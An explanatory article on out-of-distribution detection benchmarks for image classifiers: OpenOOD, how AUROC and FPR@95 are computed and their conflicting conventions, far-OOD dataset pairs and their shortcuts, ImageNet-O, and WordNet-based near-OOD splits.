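# Near-OOD Benchmarks and the OpenOOD Evaluation Suite

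## How out-of-distribution detection is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs that belong to none of the classes a classifier was trained on. For images, researchers test it by mixing photographs of the known classes with photographs of other things and measuring how well a detector tells them apart. Early benchmarks used other things that looked very different from the known classes, such as house numbers for a classifier of animals and vehicles. Near-OOD benchmarks use unknown classes that resemble the known ones. OpenOOD, a public suite of code, test sets and results first released in 2022, runs many detectors on both kinds of benchmark under the same rules.

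A classifier trained on ImageNet-1K, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, can only answer with one of those classes. Sea lion is one of them but fur seal is not, so the classifier may well label a photograph of a fur seal "sea lion" with high confidence. Nothing in that output marks the answer as a guess. Even the best pairing of classifier and detector tested in *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) accepted 98% of the paper's Galápagos fur seals as known classes. Safety researchers took an interest because, as *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) argued, anomaly detectors can warn the operators of a powerful system about hazards and flag new kinds of misuse.

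### Known classes, unknown classes and changed appearance

An in-distribution (ID) image shows at least one class that the classifier learned, and an OOD image shows none. Bitterwolf and colleagues apply this strictly and count classes in the background, so a photograph of a fur seal is not OOD if a sea lion is lying behind the seal. An OOD test set that includes such images has ID contamination, and a detector that correctly recognizes the sea lion is scored as wrong.

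*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which introduces the second version of the suite, also defines OOD formally. One distribution is OOD relative to another if almost all of its probability lies in a region where the other has almost none. These distributions are over pairs of image and label, so a fur seal labelled "fur seal" has probability zero under ImageNet-1K, however much the picture looks like a sea lion. The detector receives only the image, so a class can be clearly OOD by this definition and still very hard to detect.

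Test images can differ from training images in two ways. Semantic shift changes which classes the images show, as when fur seals replace sea lions. Covariate shift changes how the images look while the classes stay the same, as when a sea lion appears blurred, in a drawing, or in a photograph from another source. Standard OOD detection targets semantic shift. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same distinction to sort the neighbouring fields. Sensory anomaly detection looks for covariate shift. Open-set recognition looks for semantic shift and must also classify the known classes correctly, so it differs from OOD detection only in how researchers build the tests. Open-set papers usually split one dataset into known and unknown classes, while OOD papers keep the whole dataset as ID and use other datasets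 as OOD.

When the unknown images come from a different dataset, they differ from the known images in both class and source, and a detector can score well by detecting the change of source alone. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) report this complaint about early benchmarks in *OpenOOD*, the paper on the suite's first version. Full-spectrum detection is a harder test that guards against this problem. It counts images of known classes with a changed appearance, such as a blurry photo of a dog, as ID, and the detector must still accept them.

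Benchmarks divide unknown images into near-OOD and far-OOD by how much they resemble the known classes. For CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues count photographs of other objects, such as apples and bottles, as near, and digits and textures as far. ImageNet-1K has so many different classes that they found no clear way to divide the images by meaning, so they sorted the test sets by how hard they were for detectors. Near-OOD is therefore harder on ImageNet partly by construction, and the size of the gap in difficulty is more informative than its existence.

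### From a score to a decision

A detector is built on a trained network, called its backbone. The backbone's second-to-last layer turns an image into a list of numbers called features (2,048 of them in ResNet-50, a common backbone). The last layer turns the features into one number per class, called logits and written z₁ to z_K for K classes. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j), where the sum runs over all classes. These probabilities always add up to one, so softmax can't assign any probability to "none of these".

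A post-hoc detector adds a scoring rule to a trained backbone without changing its weights. In Zhang and colleagues' notation, the detector flags an image x as OOD if its score S(x) is at least a threshold λ, and accepts it as ID otherwise. Bitterwolf and colleagues use the opposite sign, with high scores for ID images. The sign doesn't affect the decisions as long as the threshold flips too, but it is easy to misread a paper by assuming the wrong one.

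The scoring rules differ mainly in what they read from the backbone, and Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, group 21 of them on that basis. These are the ones that matter most for the near-OOD record:

- Maximum softmax probability (MSP), the standard baseline, takes the largest of the class probabilities. A low value marks the image as unusual.
- Maximum logit takes the largest logit and skips the softmax. Logits of 12, 6 and 5 give the same top probability as 6, 0 and −1 (99.7% in both cases), because softmax keeps only the differences, while the maximum logit drops from 12 to 6.
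- Energy is −log Σ exp(z_k), so every class contributes and not only the winner. High energy means unusual.
- The nearest-neighbour score (KNN) is the distance from the image's features to those of its k-th closest training image.
- Mahalanobis distance measures how far the features lie from the closest class average, and it counts a deviation for more in directions where the training images vary little.
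- ReAct caps unusually large features at a ceiling and then computes the energy.
- ASH sets most of the features to zero, keeping only the largest, and usually scales up what remains before computing the energy. ReAct and ASH are both forms of activation shaping.

None of these rules includes a threshold, so whoever deploys the detector has to choose one. Much of the trouble with the metrics comes from this choice.

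### AUROC and FPR@95 by hand

Zhang and colleagues state the formal goal of detection as a small "open space risk", meaning that OOD inputs should make up as small a share as possible of what the detector accepts. A detector could meet this goal perfectly by accepting one typical ID image and rejecting every other image. Benchmarks therefore use metrics that count both accepted OOD images and rejected ID images.

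Suppose a test has 20 photographs of sea lions (ID) and 10 of fur seals (OOD). Detectors A and B each rank all 30 from 1 (most ordinary) to 30 (most unusual), and each photograph's rank is its score.

| Detector | Scores of the 20 ID images | Scores of the 10 OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1–17, 20, 26, 30 | 18, 19, 21–25, 27–29 |
| B | 1–4, 6, 7, 9–11, 13–23 | 5, 8, 12, 24–30 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD image gets a more unusual score than a random ID image. Random scoring would give about 50%. With 20 ID and 10 OOD images, there are 200 pairs. For detector A, the OOD images ranked 18 and 19 each outrank 17 ID images, which gives 34 correct pairs. The five ranked 21 to 25 each outrank 18, which adds 90, and the three ranked 27 to 29 each outrank 19, which adds 57. The total is 181 of 200, an AUROC of 90.5%.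 For detector B, the seven OOD images ranked 24 to 30 each outrank all 20 ID images, which gives 140 correct pairs, but the ones ranked 5, 8 and 12 outrank only 4, 6 and 9. The total is 159 of 200, an AUROC of 79.5%.

FPR@95 is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. Most commonly, this means the share of OOD images the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the ID images. In this example, that is 19 of the 20 sea lions. The lowest threshold at which detector A accepts 19 sea lions is 27. Seven of the ten fur seals score below that, so its FPR@95 is 70%. For detector B, the threshold is 23. It accepts only the fur seals at 5, 8 and 12, so its FPR@95 is 30%.

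Detector A is 11 points better on AUROC, and detector B is 40 points better on FPR@95. Detector A gave high scores to a couple of odd-looking sea lions, which puts few pairs in the wrong order but raises the threshold above most of the fur seals' scores. Detector B gave three fur seals scores well inside the sea lions' range. That puts dozens of pairs in the wrong order, but FPR@95 counts each missed fur seal once, however low its score.

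Neither metric accounts for how rare OOD images are. If detector B runs at this threshold on 10,000 photographs, of which 100 are OOD, and its rates stay the same, it catches 70 of the OOD images but also flags 5% of the 9,900 known ones, producing 495 false alarms. Hendrycks and colleagues asked for detectors with a low false alarm rate because operators get alarm fatigue, and a good benchmark score does not show whether a detector meets that requirement.

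Both metrics would be the same for any other toy scores in the same order. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) object to this in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*. They simulated two detectors, each with an AUROC of 100%. One put a wide gap between ID and OOD scores, and the other put them so close together that a slightly misplaced threshold would cause many errors. They propose a replacement metric, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which is the average of the areas under the two error rates when each is plotted against the threshold. Lower is better. The detector with the wide gap has an AUTC of 5.2%, and the other has an AUTC of 42.7%.

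The complaint is fair, but Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling the scores changes AUTC, even if the order of the images stays the same. That makes it hard to compare energy scores with probabilities. OpenOOD v1.5 and *Fi-ImageNet-1k* both still use AUROC and FPR@95.

### The two meanings of FPR@95

A false positive rate depends on which class counts as positive, and researchers never agreed on that. If ID is positive, FPR@95 is the rate in the toy example, which is the share of unknown images the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known images. If OOD is positive, FPR@95 is the share of known images the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to flag 95% of unknown images.

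The toy detectors show how much this can matter. Catching nine of the ten fur seals is only 90%, so the OOD-positive version requires catching all ten. Detector A does that with a threshold of 18, which also flags three of the 20 sea lions (those scoring 20, 26 and 30), or 15%. Detector B needs a threshold of 5 to catch its lowest-scoring fur seal, and that threshold also flags 16 sea lions, or 80%.

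| Detector | AUROC | FPR@95, ID positive | FPR@95, OOD positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90.5% | 70% | 15% |
| B | 79.5% | 30% | 80% |

Even with the same images and scores, the best detector can change depending on whether the threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD images or to accept 95% of ID images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found a similar effect in simulations. One simulated detector, with an AUROC of 84.7%, wrongly flagged 46% of ID images under the first convention but missed 80% of OOD images under the second.

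OpenOOD has used both conventions. Yang and colleagues treated ID as positive in the 2022 paper, while Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive in the v1.5 paper, citing the machine learning convention that anomalies are the positive class. By that definition, the v1.5 FPR@95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged as OOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues and Rozumnyi and colleagues instead report the share of OOD images accepted as ID, and *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) explicitly states the same accept-or-reject rule. Numbers from these papers cannot go in the same column as the v1.5 figures, even when the dataset, backbone and metric name all match. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) traces this inconsistency through the literature and finds papers that cite one another but switch conventions without saying so.

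The ID-positive version is more practical for deployment because its threshold depends only on images of known classes, which the operator has, and does not change with the unknown images. The OOD-positive threshold requires a sample of the unknown images in advance and changes with every new test set. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues criticise such thresholds and want a single threshold, tuned on ID data or a separate validation set, then held fixed across all the OOD test sets. The OOD-positive rate is still a reasonable measure of how many false alarms an operator must tolerate to catch nearly all unknown images. FPR@95 without further comment means the ID-positive rate.

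AUROC does not depend on which class is treated as positive. Swapping the positive class and reversing the scores leaves each of the 200 pairs right or wrong as before. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), a third metric that OpenOOD reports, changes with the choice of positive class and with the numbers of in-distribution and OOD images. AUROC is therefore the safer metric for comparing results between papers.

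## Far-OOD dataset pairs and their saturation

The easiest way to get images of unknown classes is to take them from another existing dataset. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) turned this into an evaluation procedure in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They trained a classifier on one dataset, mixed its test images with images from an unrelated one, and measured how well the maximum softmax probability (MSP) separated the two. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the AUROC was already 95% against photographs of scenes such as rooms and landscapes, and 97% against random noise, so later detectors could improve by at most about five points.

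In the same paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested text classifiers by holding out topics from a single dataset instead of using a second one. A classifier trained on 15 newsgroup topics reached an AUROC of only 75% when the other five topics served as OOD. Two similar tests on news stories gave 92% and 95%, so held-out classes aren't always hard to detect. Later work on images mostly used the two-dataset approach.

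### The CIFAR pairs and ODIN

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) supplied many of the test sets that later CIFAR papers used. It drew on Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and LSUN, a collection of ten kinds of scene. To match CIFAR's 32-by-32-pixel images, it used two versions of each set, one with a small patch cut from each picture ("crop") and one with the whole picture shrunk ("resize"). It also included iSUN, another set of shrunken scenes, and two kinds of noise. Other researchers added SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street.

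The paper's detector, ODIN, modifies the MSP baseline by dividing the logits by a large number, the temperature, before the softmax. At a temperature of 1,000, the score depends almost entirely on how far the top logit is above the average of the others. ODIN also shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability, which tends to raise the score more for known images than for unknown ones. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, FPR@95 on cropped Tiny ImageNet fell from 34.7% to 4.3%. AUROC on the five photographic test sets was between 98.2% and 99.2%.

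Liang and colleagues chose the temperature and the size of the pixel shift separately for each OOD dataset, using 1,000 of its images. An operator who doesn't know which OOD inputs will appear can't do this. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) chose the size of the pixel shift using only ID images. However, Liang and colleagues reported that the choice of OOD images for tuning hardly mattered, so the tuning probably explains little of the improvement.

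In another experiment in the ODIN paper, which is harder to explain away, Liang and colleagues split the 100 classes of small images in CIFAR-100 into 80 known and 20 unknown classes. They trained a DenseNet on the known classes and tested it on the unknown ones and on the borrowed datasets.

| OOD test set | FPR@95, MSP | FPR@95, ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet (crop) | 72.9% | 22.7% |
| LSUN (resize) | 84.9% | 45.9% |
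| The 20 held-out CIFAR-100 classes | 84.1% | 81.1% |

Under MSP, the downsampled LSUN scenes and the held-out classes appeared equally hard to detect. ODIN nearly halved the error on the scenes but reduced the error on the held-out classes by only three points, so its improvement came mostly from something other than better detection of new classes.

Scores on the CIFAR pairs have since come close to the maximum. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, trained a small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. Plain MSP reached 93.7% AUROC against SVHN and averaged 93.4% over six borrowed datasets. Outlier Exposure, which also trains the network to give every class equal probability on extra outlier images, nearly saturated the same tests. Wang and colleagues attribute much of this performance to overlap between the extra outliers and the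 test sets in feature space. The advantage did not carry over to their larger ImageNet tests.

### What pixel statistics give away

In *Detecting semantic anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2019) tested how much of far-OOD performance requires a neural network. They modelled the pixel values of CIFAR-10 in each colour channel with a mixture of three bell curves, which is close to a smoothed histogram and contains no information about shapes. They measured average precision, an estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing gives an average precision equal to the share of OOD images in the test set. The pixel model reached 99.0% on resized Tiny ImageNet, 99.8% on resized LSUN and 99.2% on iSUN. When they held out one CIFAR-10 class at a time, it averaged 11.2%, against a chance level of about 10%.

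The model scored only 58.1% on one of the borrowed sets, cropped LSUN, because many of the patches are nearly uniform in colour and the model assigned them fairly high probability. Measuring the strength of the edges in each image raised the score to about 87.5%, again without recognizing any objects.

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) found, in an appendix to *CSI*, that a faulty resizing procedure had left artificial noise in the released files of resized LSUN and resized ImageNet. To show how easily this noise distinguished the images from the known data, they summed the squared differences between neighbouring pixels in each image and scored the image by how far its total lay from the training average. They then built new test sets with a correct resizing function. The table compares this smoothness score with an ordinary ResNet-18 classifier scored by MSP, and with CSI, the paper's own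 method, which also trains the network to distinguish rotated copies of an image from the original. All values are AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the known data.

| OOD test set | Smoothness score | Ordinary classifier | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 85.9% | 88.6% | 97.9% |
| LSUN, faulty resizing | 95.7% | 90.7% | 97.7% |
| ImageNet, faulty resizing | 90.5% | 88.3% | 97.6% |
| LSUN, correct resizing | 44.1% | 87.5% | 93.5% |
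| ImageNet, correct resizing | 52.8% | 87.4% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1% | 85.8% | 92.2% |

A one-line formula beat a trained classifier on the faulty files but did no better than chance on the corrected sets. The classifier lost only three points on LSUN and one on ImageNet, so it had not relied heavily on the noise. CSI lost about four points on each, which suggests that the faulty files inflated apparent progress more than they inflated the baseline's score. However, the corrected sets contain different photographs, which may account for part of the change.

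Smoothness alone reaches 86% on SVHN because close-ups of house numbers have different pixel statistics from photographs of animals and vehicles. A resizing fault isn't needed to explain this result.

In the last rows, with correct resizing, the ordinary classifier scores 87.5% on LSUN scenes, which are nominally far-OOD, and 85.8% on CIFAR-100, which is nominally near-OOD. An image-processing bug caused much of the apparent gap between far-OOD and near-OOD on these pairs.

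### Ahmed and Courville's case against dataset pairs

Ahmed and Courville object to the practice of pairing datasets itself, so a better resizing function would not have resolved their criticism. They argue that "different from the training data" has no useful meaning until someone specifies the task. A bed in the middle of a kitchen is an anomaly for a scene classifier, but an object recognizer should still label it as a bed despite the odd setting.

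For object recognition, a detector should flag semantic shift and tolerate covariate shift, such as a new camera or a different level of image compression. Dataset pairs mix the two, so improving a detector on them may train it to flag changes it should ignore. Choosing a more similar dataset doesn't remove the covariate shift, because every dataset has quirks from how people collected it. Tiny ImageNet is also a flawed test for CIFAR-10 because both contain dogs, cats, frogs and birds.

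Their alternative is to hold out one class at a time, train on the rest of the same dataset, and average the results. They did this for CIFAR-10, for the similar STL-10, and for five groups of ImageNet classes: hounds (12 classes), cars (10), snakes (9), spiders (6) and fungi (6). They had in mind practical cases such as detecting an unrecorded species in a wildlife survey or a new disease with a diagnostic tool.

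On CIFAR-10, MSP had a mean average precision of 34.9% and ODIN 36.6%, although the classifiers were about 96% accurate on the known classes. With automobiles held out, MSP scored 14.1%, barely above chance, presumably because trucks remained among the known classes. On the spiders, it scored 21.2%, where chance was 16.7%. Ahmed and Courville fixed ODIN's settings in advance for these tests because they had ruled out tuning on examples of the anomaly.

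Held-out classes also have shortcuts. Ahmed and Courville point out that ringneck snakes usually appear in somebody's hands and race cars on race tracks, so a detector could react to the hands or the track. They recommend holding out each class in turn because a single fixed split might happen to favour a detector that relies on such a cue.

*No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) objects that Ahmed and Courville tried only two detectors on three datasets, and so missed how often detector rankings change from one dataset to the next. This is a fair criticism of their experiments, but it doesn't affect their argument. A more serious weakness is their claim that only a change of object is worth detecting. If a camera breaks and starts sending noise, its operator surely wants to know. Ahmed and Courville allow that the old pairs may have some value as a very preliminary check, which seems about right.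 A detector that can't separate house numbers from frogs should not go into use, but passing that test is very little evidence that it can detect unknown animals.

The complaint has persisted beyond the CIFAR pairs. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that because semantic shift is vaguely defined, some benchmarks are too trivial and others contain OOD images that no detector could be expected to catch.

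### The four-source ImageNet suite

Huang and Li (2021) moved far-OOD evaluation to ImageNet-1K in *MOS* to test detection at a larger scale. When they trained the same architecture on random subsets of ImageNet classes, the FPR@95 of MSP rose from 17.3% with 50 known classes to 76.9% with 1,000. Near-perfect results on a ten-class benchmark may therefore not carry over to a thousand classes.

They assembled the OOD images from four existing collections:

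- iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, from which they took 10,000 images of 110 kinds of plant.
- SUN, the scene database, from which they took 10,000 images of 50 mostly natural scenes, such as forests and icebergs.
- Places, another scene database, from which they took 10,000 images in 50 categories.
- Textures, 5,640 images of surface patterns, which they used whole.

Huang and Li selected the classes by hand to avoid overlap with those in ImageNet-1K, but Places and Textures turned out to contain objects from those ImageNet classes. The images are also larger, so they don't need to be shrunk to 32 pixels. They still come from other datasets, though, and Wang and colleagues cite Places against ImageNet as a test that mixes semantic and covariate shift.

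The MOS detector sorts the 1,000 classes into eight broad groups, such as animals, plants and artifacts, and gives each group an extra output called "others". During training, a picture of a dog counts as "others" in every group except animals. At test time, the detector uses the lowest "others" probability across the eight groups as its score. A known object should have a low probability in its own group, while an unknown one should have high probabilities in all of them. Huang and Li compared MOS with existing detectors on one backbone, a 101-layer residual network called BiT-S-R101x1, and retrained only its last layer. The table gives FPR@95, which would be 95% for random scores.

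| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 63.7% | 80.0% | 81.4% | 82.7% | 77.0% |
| Energy | 64.9% | 65.3% | 73.0% | 80.9% | 71.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 96.3% | 88.4% | 89.8% | 52.2% | 81.7% |
| MOS | 9.3% | 40.6% | 49.5% | 60.4% | 40.0% |

These tests were not easy in 2021. Results also varied a lot between datasets. Mahalanobis distance did worse than guessing on iNaturalist but beat MOS on Textures, so the averages would have been different in a suite with two texture sets and one plant set.

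Later progress came partly from new detectors and partly from new backbones, and the two contributions are easy to confuse. CLIP is trained on images and their captions, so it can compare a photograph directly with the names of the classes. Maximum concept matching (MCM, 2022) applies a softmax to those comparisons and takes the largest value. NegLabel (2024) adds roughly 10,000 words that are not class names and checks whether the image matches them better than the class names. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) reran both methods for *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* and obtained an average FPR@95 of 42.7% for MCM and 26.0% for NegLabel on the four sources, close to the published figures.

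The error fell by 37 points between MSP and MOS on the BiT backbone, and by 17 points between MCM and NegLabel on CLIP. The two series don't belong on one curve because they are not directly comparable. MOS scores slightly better than MCM, but its backbone was trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, while MCM needs only the class names. These results are also much less saturated than those on the CIFAR pairs, since NegLabel still accepts one unknown image in four.

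### How far is "far"?

Huang and Li's selection rule concerned class names, but the suite became the traditional far-OOD test for ImageNet. De la Jara and colleagues checked whether its images also look far from ImageNet's. They split the 50 validation images of each ImageNet class into 25 gallery images and 25 test images. For every test image, and for 5,000 images from each of the suite's four sources, they found the most similar gallery image in CLIP's feature space. Then they set a threshold that 95% of the ImageNet test images passed.

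Between 93.7% and 99.3% of the supposedly far images also passed the threshold, depending on the source. Random scores would have let through 95%. At that threshold, similarity to the nearest ImageNet photograph therefore barely helps distinguish ImageNet images from those in the four sources.

The datasets are distinguishable, and De la Jara and colleagues do not claim otherwise. In their own NegLabel result, CLIP rejects about three quarters of the same kinds of images when it compares them with words instead of photographs. The threshold also depends on the 5% of ImageNet images that resemble the gallery least, and with only 25 gallery images per class, some ordinary photographs may lack a close match. Ahmed and Courville's criticism could still apply to the suite, because CLIP's features are not pixel statistics and a detector could still be picking up differences in cameras or compression.

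The test undermines the idea that far-OOD images lie beyond the known data. SVHN is far from CIFAR-10 in both its classes and its pixels, but a forest image from SUN is far from ImageNet only in that "forest" is not one of the 1,000 classes. ImageNet has many photographs of animals in front of trees, so a detector has to notice that the animal is missing. "Far" in this suite describes the labels and doesn't guarantee that the images look different or that a detector will reject them easily.

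De la Jara and colleagues found that a photograph labelled "igloo" in Places also appears in the ImageNet validation set with slightly different compression. One duplicate has no visible effect on a score averaged over thousands of images, but a test containing both copies requires the detector to accept the ImageNet copy and reject the Places copy, even though they differ only in compression.

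## Near-OOD sets chosen by class distance or classifier error

Researchers can avoid the source differences of the far-OOD pairs by taking the unknown classes from the same collection as the known ones. ImageNet alone has thousands of candidate classes, too many to compare by eye, so researchers have mostly selected them with automatic rules, which differ in how they define a near class.

### Splitting one dataset

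The simplest way to choose a near-OOD set is to leave some of a dataset's classes out of training. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, describe the splits that open-set papers had settled on. For CIFAR-10, researchers train on six classes and test on the other four, and for Tiny ImageNet, they train on 20 and test on 180. They usually average results over five splits. For CIFAR+10, they train on four CIFAR-10 classes and take ten unknown classes from CIFAR-100, and for CIFAR+50 they take 50.

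The difficulty of a random split depends on chance. For example, a CIFAR-10 split may put cats among the known classes and dogs among the unknown ones, which creates a close pair, or it may put both among the known classes. Averaging over five splits reduces this variation, but the average doesn't show how close the unknown classes were to the known ones.

Vaze and colleagues also object that a handful of known classes doesn't establish what counts as a class. Suppose a classifier trained on Labradors and British Shorthair cats receives a poodle. The poodle is unknown if the categories are breeds but known if they are "dog" and "cat", and the training labels don't determine which is meant. CIFAR+10 has a related problem. Its known classes might be airplane, automobile, ship and truck, while the unknown ones might include bee, porcupine and baby. A detector could separate these by low-level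 differences between pictures of vehicles and living things, so the test isn't reliably "near" even though the images share a source.

The scores on these splits were also hard to interpret, because the usual baseline was weak. For years, papers compared their methods with an MSP result of 57.7% AUROC on Tiny ImageNet. Vaze and colleagues traced this result to networks trained for only 30 passes through the data. Their simplest version, trained for 100 passes, reached 68.9%. When they improved the training further and used the maximum logit as the score, the same small architecture reached 83.0% on Tiny ImageNet, 93.6% on the CIFAR-10 split and 97.9% on CIFAR+10.

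### CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100

Zhang and colleagues accept that splits suit near-OOD research but object that they shrink the problem, since a six-class classifier is less realistic. Pairing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 avoids this, because the two have different classes and a classifier can learn all the classes of one while the other supplies the unknown images. There is little covariate shift between them because both are subsets of Tiny Images, a much larger collection of small photographs. OpenOOD v1.5 uses each as a near-OOD set for the other. It also uses Tiny ImageNet as a second near-OOD set for both, after removing 1,203 images that overlap with CIFAR classes. Tiny ImageNet comes from a different source, so it reintroduces some covariate shift.

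*RankOOD* (2025) still uses CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as known data to compare near-OOD detectors. It lists plain MSP at 88.0% AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the known data and 80.3% with CIFAR-100.

Sharing a source does not make classes similar, however. Apples in CIFAR-100 and airplanes in CIFAR-10, for example, have little in common beyond being photographed objects. A shared source also does not guarantee the hardest test. When Vaze and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and scored it by maximum logit, random noise was harder to detect than CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 73.5% compared with 77.7%. A stronger network from other researchers showed the same order, with 78.9% for noise and 83.2% for CIFAR-10. The better reason to use the CIFAR pair is probably that it holds the source nearly constant.

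Winkens and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to measure how confusable two datasets are, called the confusion log probability (CLP). *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) sets out a version for each known class. For an unknown image x, N classifiers each assign a probability to the known class k, and the average is

c_k(x) = (1/N) Σ_j p^j(ŷ = k | x).

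Averaging c_k(x) over all images in the unknown test set D, then taking the logarithm, gives

CLP_k = log( (1/|D|) Σ_x c_k(x) ).

If the classifiers give "truck" an average probability of 1% on the unknown images, the CLP for trucks is log 0.01, or −4.6. At 0.1% it is −6.9. Values closer to zero mean more confusion.

The classifiers must have the unknown classes among their possible answers, though the formula alone doesn't make this obvious. With handwritten digits as the known classes and pictures of clothing as the unknown ones, the paper reports CLP values from −7.26 to −7.15, which correspond to a probability of less than 0.1% for each digit. If a classifier could answer only with the ten digits, their probabilities would add up to 100%, so at least one digit would average 10% or more and the CLP would be at least −2.3.

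The measure therefore needs labelled images of the unknown classes, which a benchmark's designers have and an operator usually doesn't. It also doesn't quite measure the difficulty of a detector's task, because a network trained only on sea lions may fail to tell them from fur seals even if a network trained on both separates them easily. The 2022 paper sets the boundary between near and far at −6.5, or an average probability of about 0.15%. Some pairs have known classes on both sides of that boundary, and the paper calls them "near & far".

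Winkens and colleagues also proposed a training method. *Masked Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2021) describes it as training a network to learn the class labels and, at the same time, to give altered copies of one image similar features (the SimCLR loss). In that paper's own comparison on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, adding the SimCLR loss during fine-tuning barely changed accuracy and slightly raised AUROC. The paper conjectures that training on class labels alone encourages a network to discard differences that don't help it tell the known classes apart, including some that would reveal an unknown class.

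### ImageNet-O and the errors of one ResNet-50

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, used a classifier's mistakes to build ImageNet-O. They started from ImageNet-21K, the full ImageNet database of about 14 million images in roughly 21,000 classes, and removed everything belonging to ImageNet-1K. They ran a ResNet-50 on the rest and kept images that it assigned to an ImageNet-1K class with high confidence. From these they picked 2,000 clear images by hand. The graduate students checking the images memorized the ImageNet-1K classes so that they could reject any picture showing one.

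Some ImageNet-O classes are near in the everyday sense that they resemble a known class. The set contains pictures of T. rex, for example, and Triceratops is a known class. But the selection rule doesn't require any resemblance, so the set also includes verdigris, the green coating that forms on copper, and the photosphere, the visible surface of the sun. These images qualified because the ResNet-50 assigned them to known classes with high confidence.

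For the test, Hendrycks and colleagues used only 200 of the 1,000 classes as ID, chosen to cover most broad categories. They reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) with OOD as the positive class. The test set has 10,000 ID images (50 validation images per class) and 2,000 OOD images, so random scoring would give an AUPR of about 16.7%. All results below use MSP.

| Backbone | AUPR on ImageNet-O |
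|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 16.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 18.0% |
| DeiT-small, a vision transformer | 20.9% |
| DeiT-base, a larger version | 24.8% |

The ResNet-50 does slightly worse than chance because Hendrycks and colleagues selected the images on which it fails. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) argue in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* that this biases the set against ResNet-50 with MSP. Of the 525 ImageNet classifiers they tested on it, ResNet-50 had the lowest AUROC, and many of the others did quite well.

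Networks A and B might make equally many confident mistakes on ImageNet-21K, but on different images. A test set that keeps only network A's mistakes will make network B look better, although neither is the better detector. This matters for benchmarks because ResNet-50 is a common backbone and MSP is the standard baseline. Zhang and colleagues leave ImageNet-O out of OpenOOD v1.5 and criticize another software library for including it.

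Hendrycks and colleagues partly answered this concern by noting that the images are also hard for networks that played no part in the selection. DenseNet-121 does as badly as ResNet-50, and even DeiT-base is only eight points above chance. The images therefore expose some weaknesses that networks share, but they can't be used to measure how much worse ResNet-50 is than other networks, because the selection affects its score but mostly not theirs.

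The evidence of bias against MSP as a score is weaker. If the images were hard only for MSP, another score should do better on them. Across more than ten models, Hendrycks and colleagues found that the maximum logit did slightly worse than MSP. That isn't a strong test, since the two scores are usually high on the same images.

ImageNet-O is also meant for backbones that have never trained on ImageNet-21K, which contains all of ImageNet-O's images. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such training makes the test trivial. Their ResNet-50 improved only from 16.2% to 21.9% with this pretraining, so it doesn't guarantee a high score, but a high score may reflect the pretraining rather than an ability to detect unknown classes. The same caution applies to every set that draws its unknown classes from ImageNet-21K.

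### Distance in the WordNet hierarchy

Choosing near-OOD data by class instead of by image avoids dependence on any one network. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a hierarchical database of concepts in which "elephant" falls under "placental", then "mammal", "vertebrate" and "animal". Vaze and colleagues used this hierarchy to build the ImageNet part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB).

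The Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) draws its ImageNet test classes from a cleaned version of ImageNet-21K with about 11,000 classes, excluding the 1,000 known ones. It ranks the remaining classes by their total distance to all the known classes, measured in steps along the WordNet tree. SSB-easy contains 1,000 distant classes and SSB-hard contains 1,000 close ones, with 50,000 test images in each set. OpenOOD v1.5 uses a version of SSB-hard with 980 classes and 49,000 images.

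A toy tree shows how the sum works. Suppose "object" has two branches, "animal" and "artifact". "Mammal" is below "animal" and has the branches "seal" and "dog", while "vehicle" is below "artifact". The known classes are sea lion (under "seal"), dalmatian (under "dog") and truck (under "vehicle"). The unknown classes are fur seal (under "seal"), aardvark (directly under "mammal") and hearse (under "vehicle").

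The path from fur seal to sea lion has two steps, one up to "seal" and one down. The path from fur seal to dalmatian has four, passing through "seal", "mammal" and "dog". The path to truck has seven, because it must go all the way up to "object" before coming back down.

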